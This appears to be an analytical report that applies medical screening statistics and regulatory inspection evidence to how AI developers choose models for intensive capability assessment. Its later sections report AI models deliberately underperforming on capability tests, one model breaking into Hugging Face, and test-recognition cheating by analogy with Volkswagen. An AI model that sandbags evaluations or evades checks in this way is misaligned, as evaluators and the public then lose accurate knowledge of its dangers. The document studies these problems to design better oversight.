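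*Two-phase epidemiological surveys in psychiatric research* (Dunn, Pickles and colleagues, 1999) describes a hypothetical survey of 100 people. A questionnaire identifies 30 as likely to have a psychiatric disorder and 70 as unlikely. Researchers interview 15 of the first group and 14 of the second, so each interview represents two people in the first group and five in the second. They find 11 people with a disorder in the first group and 4 in the second. The estimated total is 11 × 2 + 4 × 5 = 42 people. The questionnaire flagged 22 of these, so its sensitivity is 52%. If the interviews were not weighted, it would appear to be 11/15, or 73%.

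For estimating a screen's sensitivity, the best number of checks in each group is roughly proportional to √[(1 − p)/p], where p is the share of true cases in that group. In the 200-case example, this gives 1.5 for flagged cases and 9.2 for cleared ones, so about 14% of the checks should go to flagged cases. Flagged cases make up 13.5% of all cases, so checking the same share of each group would be almost as good.

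Flagged cases should be checked more when the screen is less sensitive. Irwig, Glasziou and colleagues (1994), in *Efficient study designs to assess the accuracy of screening tests*, consider a disease that affects 1% of people and a screen with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.99. Flagged cases should then be 6.2% of those checked, compared with 1.7% if flagged and unflagged cases were checked at the same rate. This reduces the total number of checks by about 11%. They find that the savings are negligible when the sensitivity is above 0.8.

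A developer, however, needs to assess flagged models for safety reasons, not just to measure how well the screen works. It should then spend any remaining budget for this measurement on models the screen cleared.

It can also divide the cleared cases by score. Suppose 40 of the 173 have scores just below the cut-off, and both misses are among them. Checking 20 of these 40 would give a 76% chance of finding at least one miss, compared with 22% for 20 drawn from all 173. But if the screen can't detect a particular danger, the misses could have very low scores, as they did in Flanders. Checking 15 of the 40 and 5 of the other 133 would be a reasonable compromise. It would still give a 62% chance of finding at least one miss if both were near the cut-off, and some chance of finding a miss elsewhere.

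Dunn and colleagues criticise studies that check nobody in the lowest-scoring group and assume it contains no true cases. That assumption can be justified by outside evidence, such as a model's failure at a task that any dangerous model could do. Otherwise, they advise checking enough low scorers to estimate reliably how many are true cases.

The best division depends on the accuracy figures that the study is meant to estimate. *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification* describes starting with a small pilot and using its results to plan the next wave of checks. Researchers often have to adjust their plans anyway. In *Accuracy of the Whooley questions and the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale*, a study of depression in early pregnancy, researchers planned to interview 400 women who screened positive and 200 who screened negative. Fewer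 women than expected joined the first group, so the researchers changed the target to 300 of each. Developers could make similar changes, provided they recorded each model's chance of being chosen.

### Where AI models differ from patients

The main difficulty is the small number of models. Even with 7,398 people, the German study could not measure sensitivity precisely. At the rate in the example, five developers would need 37 years to produce that many model-domain pairs.

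The 200 pairs also contain less information than 200 unrelated patients would. A developer often builds its next model from the last one, so if a screen misses a danger in one model, it will probably miss it in the next. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases in each related group and r is the correlation within a group. If each developer's four models in a domain had a correlation of 0.5, the 200 pairs would provide only as much information as 80 independent ones. The correlation also has an advantage, because a miss in one model is a strong reason to check its relatives.

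Developers also lack a reliable final diagnosis. In the Scottish study, colonoscopy missed only 16 of the 289 cancers that followed a positive stool test, but intensive assessments of AI models are probably much less reliable. With a sensitivity of 0.6, they would confirm only about five of the eight dangerous cases that the screen flagged in the 200-case example, and the chance of finding a miss among 20 cleared cases would fall from 22% to about 13%. If both stages tested a model with the same poor prompts, they would tend to miss the same dangers, and the screen would look better than it was.

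Giving flagged models an uplift trial and cleared models only a short session with experts would save money, but it can distort estimates of the screen's accuracy. De Groot and colleagues describe a medical study with this flaw, which examined whether doctors could rule out a fracture by asking patients to straighten their elbows. Patients who failed the test were supposed to have an X-ray, while the others got a follow-up telephone call, though some of them had an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used these X-rays to correct the results, the share of cleared patients without a fracture fell below the 97% that doctors wanted. A developer that uses two kinds of intensive assessment should report the screen's accuracy separately for each.

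AI models also change much faster than patients do. Suppose 60 of the 200 pairs were over a threshold instead of 10, and the screen were as accurate as before. It would clear 138 pairs, of which 12 would be dangerous, so the chance that a cleared pair is dangerous would rise from 1.2% to 8.7%.

The screen's sensitivity can also change. For the Dutch bowel programme, *Factors associated with interval colorectal cancer after negative FIT* reports a fall from 84.4% in the first round of screening to 73.5% in the second, based on comparing the cancers the test found with those that appeared later. Another method, based on the number of cancers expected without screening, gave 76.4% and then 79.1%. Since it is unclear whether sensitivity fell between two rounds even in a national cancer programme, a developer should be slow to assume that a screen will be as accurate on a new model as it was last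 year.

Finally, a model may deliberately underperform in a test, as GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did, whereas a tumour can't bleed less because someone is testing for blood. If a model underperformed in both the screen and the intensive assessment, random checks would find nothing wrong and the correction would give the screen a perfect score. Fine-tuning the model to do its best on similar tasks might expose the hidden ability, and a large jump in its scores would be a reason to distrust the original scores.

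A developer could also adjust a model until its score drops below the trigger for an intensive assessment, which may not make the model any less dangerous. The developer could guard against this by keeping a separate set of test questions hidden from the staff who train its models.

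## What regulators have learnt from targeting inspections

Regulators oversee far more firms than they can inspect, so many use easily obtained information, such as injury records or old ratings, to decide which ones to visit. This resembles medical screening, except that a firm can change its behaviour or its paperwork to avoid a visit.

### Workplace inspections in the United States

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. To find out what an inspection achieves, researchers need to compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that inspectors did not visit. OSHA's use of random selection provided such a comparison group.

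Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection. Injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, with a 95% interval from 2.1% to 17.7%, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers did not have the list from which the regulator had drawn the workplaces, so they matched comparison workplaces on industry, region and other characteristics. For this reason, a U.S. Department of Labor review rates the study's evidence as "moderate".

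A national OSHA programme that ran from 1999 to 2014 came closer to a true experiment. Each year, OSHA listed the workplaces that had reported the highest injury rates two years earlier. If a local office could not inspect its whole list, software randomly chose which ones to inspect. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%.

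*A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, from the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, gives a lower figure. In the analysis the researchers had specified in advance, an inspection reduced serious injuries by 4%, or 0.8 injuries, over four years. This fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). About a quarter of the workplaces that lost the lottery were inspected within the next three years anyway, which makes inspections look less effective than they are. The researchers later tried to correct for this and added a year of data, which probably explains much of the difference between the two figures. Even the lower figure would be a good return. Preventing 0.8 injuries is worth about $43,000 at the social cost Johnson and colleagues use, about $53,500 per serious injury, and an inspection cost OSHA about $3,400.

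The researchers then estimated how many injuries OSHA would have prevented with the same number of inspections under other targeting rules. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the results.

| Rule for choosing workplaces | Injuries prevented, relative to the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Lottery among those with high injury rates two years earlier (actual programme) | 1.0 |
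| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 |
| Largest predicted reduction in injuries from an inspection | 2.2 |

These gains are relative to a programme that already targeted dangerous workplaces, so the gain over purely random inspections could be larger. A model trained on the lists from 2001 to 2006 gave similar benefits when the researchers applied it to the lists from 2007 to 2010, so the gains do not depend on hindsight.

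Most of the gain comes from averaging injuries over four years instead of using a single year's figures. Conversable Economist points out that injury rates jump around from year to year, so one bad year can put a fairly safe workplace on the list. Some of the gain may also come from counting total injuries instead of injuries per worker, which sends inspectors to larger workplaces. AI developers have a similar reason not to rely on one test. OpenAI's hacking challenges and Irregular's outside tests gave opposite impressions of whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had improved on GPT-5.

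The last two rows bear on the argument that testing should go where a result could change a decision. The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), by the same researchers, explains that inspections don't necessarily do the most good at the workplaces with the worst records. But choosing workplaces by the predicted benefit of inspection did only slightly better than choosing them by predicted injuries. The difference is probably larger for AI, because an inspector can still find hazards to fix in a very dangerous workplace, while another capability test changes little for a model that already has the safeguards and would keep them whatever the result.

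OSHA held its lottery only among workplaces with high reported injury rates, so the study can't show how many dangerous ones were missing from the list. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) argues that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that fully comply with the rules. Such targeting also misses firms that under-report injuries or have hazards that haven't yet hurt anyone badly. OSHA partly allowed for this by adding to its list some workplaces that had reported very low rates or had not answered its survey. Johnson and colleagues left these out of their analysis because OSHA had chosen them for a different reason.

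### England's exemption for outstanding schools

In 2012, the Department for Education excused schools with the top rating, "outstanding", from routine inspection. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, could still inspect one if a risk assessment raised concerns or the school changed significantly, for example by taking on another age group. The risk assessments used data on exam results, staffing and complaints. The exemption ended in November 2020.

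Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022) gives the results of the first full year of inspections, 2021/22. Of the 371 exempt schools that had a full graded inspection, only 17% kept their rating. Most of the others dropped one grade to "good", but 21% fell further. Ofsted had assessed the risk at these schools many times during the exemption without finding enough cause for concern to visit.

The 83% that lost the rating are not typical of exempt schools, because Ofsted started with those that had gone longest without an inspection, an average of more than 13 years. Ofsted had also changed its inspection framework, so a school could have lost its rating without getting worse. About a fifth of all exempt schools had earned the rating in a lighter type of inspection that Ofsted used between 2006 and 2009. Whittaker reports in *More ‘outstanding’ schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?* that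 40% of exempt schools kept the top grade in a later year. This fits with the first group having gone unusually long without a visit, although inspectors' standards or schools' preparation could also have changed.

A comparison with schools that Ofsted visited during the exemption gives some idea of how well the risk assessments worked.

| | Inspections during the exemption | Graded inspections in 2021/22 |
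|---|---|---|
| Reason for the visit | Concerns or a significant change | Longest time since the last inspection |
| Number | 2,900 | 371 |
| Stayed outstanding | 29% | 17% |
| Became good | 51% | 62% |
| Fell below good | 20% | 21% |

The schools that the risk assessments never flagged did no better than those that Ofsted visited early, although they should have if the assessments had been good at finding schools in decline. The comparison is biased against the risk assessments, because the unflagged schools had gone longer without a visit and were inspected under a newer framework, and because some of the earlier visits had nothing to do with concerns. Even so, there is little sign here that a clean record on the data meant a school was still outstanding.

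Many schools left local authority control to become academies during the exemption. They were legally new schools, but they inherited the exemption from the schools they replaced. OpenAI similarly exempts models it derives from one below its High threshold. The Ofsted figures are a reason to put an expiry date on such inherited judgements, since many of the schools had new leaders and governors by the time an inspector returned.

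### Pollution inspectors' choices in Gujarat

Inspectors often know things about a firm that no formula includes. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) tested how much this knowledge helps in an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They randomly assigned half of 960 highly polluting plants to get extra inspections. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, each of these plants was certain to get a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of one in each later quarter, an average of about three a year. The regulator could not choose which of them got the extra visits.

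The plants with extra inspections received more than twice as many visits as the others, but they complied with pollution limits only slightly more often. This is probably because the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself, and the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for extreme polluters. The officials deciding on penalties did not treat the plants in the experiment more leniently, because they did not know which inspection reports came from it.

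Duflo and colleagues modelled how the regulator chooses plants to inspect, in order to separate the effect of extra visits from the effect of losing discretion. The regulator inspects half of the plants less than once a year, but may inspect those it expects to be dirtiest ten times. In the simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

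The threefold figure is less certain than the experimental result because it depends on the model, which assumes that the regulator tries to reduce pollution as much as possible. The model can't show what happens when inspectors use their discretion to do favours or avoid difficult cases. The regulator also had poor information about which plants were dirty, and better information could have improved its choices.

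This is good evidence against choosing every intensive assessment by lottery or by formula. It supports provisions like the one that allowed Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer to order a full assessment when neither the 4x rule nor the six-month rule required one. It offers less support for letting a developer decide that a model needs no further testing, because a developer that finds a dangerous capability may have to delay its own release or pay for more safeguards, while the Gujarat regulator did not have to pay for new equipment when it found a dirty plant.

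### When plants choose their auditors

The same researchers had already studied what happens when firms have more control over who checks them. Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. The plants chose and paid their own auditors, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons to measure pollution.

The system had sensible safeguards on paper. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, needed the right qualifications and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than a proper audit would usually cost, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

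Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They changed the rules for half of them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee that was high enough to cover the work.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
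- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. The new rules reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from choosing more honest auditors. The plants then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest ones reduced it most.

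Because the researchers introduced all four changes together, they could not tell from the experiment how much each contributed. A regulator that copied only the random assignment, for example, might get a much smaller improvement.

Outside evaluators of AI models have part of the same conflict of interest, because they usually work at the developer's invitation and might not be invited back after a harsh report. This doesn't always stop them from reporting unwelcome results, as SecureBio's finding about refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra shows. But Gujarat's auditors also had rules meant to protect their independence, and those rules had little effect while the plants chose and paid the auditors.

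### Staying just under the limit

Many of the false readings in Gujarat were just below the legal limit, presumably because much lower readings would have attracted more attention. Firms also adjust their size to avoid scrutiny. In Spain, a tax unit for large taxpayers more closely monitors companies with annual revenue above €6 million, and the economists Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez found in 2018 that an unusually large number of firms reported revenue just below that figure.

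OSHA's programme had a similar incentive. OSHA was 31 percentage points more likely to inspect a workplace that year or the next if its injury rate was just above the main cut-off rather than just below it. Yet Johnson and colleagues found no clustering of reported injury rates below the cut-offs. They suggest two reasons. The cut-offs usually changed every year and applied to injury rates from two years earlier, so managers could not know what rate to aim for. OSHA also audited a random sample of the injury reports and imposed large fines for inaccurate ones.

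An AI developer is more like a Gujarat plant, since it often sets the trigger score for its own screen, runs the test and reports the result. Outsiders would also find clustering hard to detect, because a developer may release only a few frontier models a year, whereas researchers could look for clustering among thousands of workplaces. For example, GPT-5.2-Codex narrowly missed OpenAI's standard for consistency in cyberattacks and GPT-5.3-Codex narrowly met it. These results aren't evidence of gaming, but they don't rule it out. An independent repeat of the test, like the ones in Gujarat, would be more informative.

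Training can change a model's score more than it changes the underlying ability. After safety training and filter updates, Amazon's model no longer met the criteria for material uplift, but this doesn't show that the model lost the knowledge. A score can also be misleadingly high if the model saw the test in training, as OpenAI feared with Astra. Neither company was gaming the tests, since Amazon was making its model safer and OpenAI checked Astra's score against newer software flaws.

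A label can also keep a model from closer scrutiny. OpenAI, for example, published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model a frontier model.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests. Software in its diesel cars recognised an official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the car's speed. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced their effect on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

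Researchers at West Virginia University found the high emissions by attaching portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Their results led regulators to investigate. More frequent laboratory tests would not have exposed the problem, because the cars would have passed every one.

AI models can produce a similar result without anyone intending it, as when GPT-5.3-Codex deliberately underperformed on some capability questions. Unlike Volkswagen's engineers, who designed their software to cheat, OpenAI has not been shown to have trained its model to do this. The effect on screening is the same because the score understates what the model can do. The closest equivalent to a road test is monitoring what models do in ordinary use, which OpenAI has begun to do more widely since it underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face. Such monitoring would catch only abilities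 the model happens to use.

### Harrington's model of targeted enforcement

Targeting can also influence firms that inspectors don't visit. *Regulatory dealing* describes how firms comply with EPA rules much of the time, even though the agency rarely pursues the violations it finds and the expected penalty is small compared with the cost of complying. In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation in which the regulator treats firms differently according to their record.

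Suppose complying with a rule costs a firm 10 a year, and the largest fine the law allows is 8. If the regulator treated every year separately, the firm would prefer to pay the fine even if it were certain of an inspection. Harrington's regulator instead divides firms into two groups:

- **Trusted firms** have a 10% chance of an inspection each year. A firm that breaks the rule pays no fine but moves to the target group.
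- **Target firms** have a 50% chance of an inspection each year. A firm that breaks the rule pays 8, while one that complies returns to the trusted group.

A target firm that never complies pays an average of 4 a year. If it complies instead, it spends a total of 20 over the average of two years before an inspection clears it. It can then break the rule as a trusted firm for an average of ten years before an inspector catches it. Over those twelve years, it spends 20, compared with 48 if it never complied. A firm that cares about future costs will therefore comply while it is in the target group, even though no single fine would make compliance worthwhile.

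The regulator achieves this with an average of two inspections every twelve years, but the firm still breaks the rule in ten of those years. Raising the inspection rate for trusted firms to 20%, with the fine and the other probabilities unchanged, would cut the average time the firm breaks the rule between spells of compliance from ten years to five.

People do not respond to these incentives as precisely as the model predicts. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) had laboratory participants move between two inspection groups with different inspection rates and fines. Participants' compliance changed less sharply than predicted. Cason and Gangadharan explain this with a simple model of people who don't always find the best strategy. *Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation for the original puzzle,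 in which the regulator tolerates some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere.

OSHA's targeting did not have this kind of effect. Among workplaces that were not inspected, those just above the cut-off had no fewer injuries the following year than those just below it. This is unsurprising, because OSHA did not tell a workplace it was on the list until an inspector arrived. Harrington's scheme works only if firms know which group they are in and what would move them to the other.

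The EU's Code of Practice has the beginnings of such a scheme, since it lets a developer do less testing for a model that is similarly safe to a reference model. But this lighter treatment depends on the models, not on the developer's past conduct. Under Harrington's scheme, a developer that wrongly claimed the lighter treatment would lose it for its later models until it passed an inspection.

### Why tax authorities keep random audits

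Tax authorities choose most audits by looking for signs of unpaid tax, but some also audit a random sample of taxpayers. The US Internal Revenue Service does this through its National Research Program, and the UK's tax authority has a random enquiry programme. The random audits are mainly for measurement, because an authority that audited only suspicious returns would face the same verification bias as a medical study that checked only positive results. The Internal Revenue Service uses the results to estimate total unpaid tax and to update the formulas that select other returns for audit.

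Random audits also leave nobody sure of avoiding one. This matters most when people know the selection rule, as a developer does when it writes the rule itself. Conversable Economist recommends keeping a random element in workplace inspections for the same reason, even though better targeting would prevent more injuries.

An authority can also choose the wrong audits if it judges them by how often they find something. Conversable Economist argues that the Internal Revenue Service audits many low-income people who claim a particular tax credit because their mistakes are easy to prove. The agency might collect more by auditing ten people with incomes above $10 million, even if nine of the audits found nothing and the tenth brought in $500,000. Similarly, severe potential harm justifies intensive assessment of an AI model even when the chance that it has crossed a threshold is small, so most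 well-chosen assessments will find that the model has not crossed one.

The Gujarat results give a rough idea of how much a regulator loses by making some inspections random. Suppose it can carry out 100 inspections, and a random inspection reduces pollution a third as much as one it chooses. Making ten of them random would lose the equivalent of about seven chosen inspections, or 7% of the total effect. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the regulator would give up the visits it expected to achieve least.
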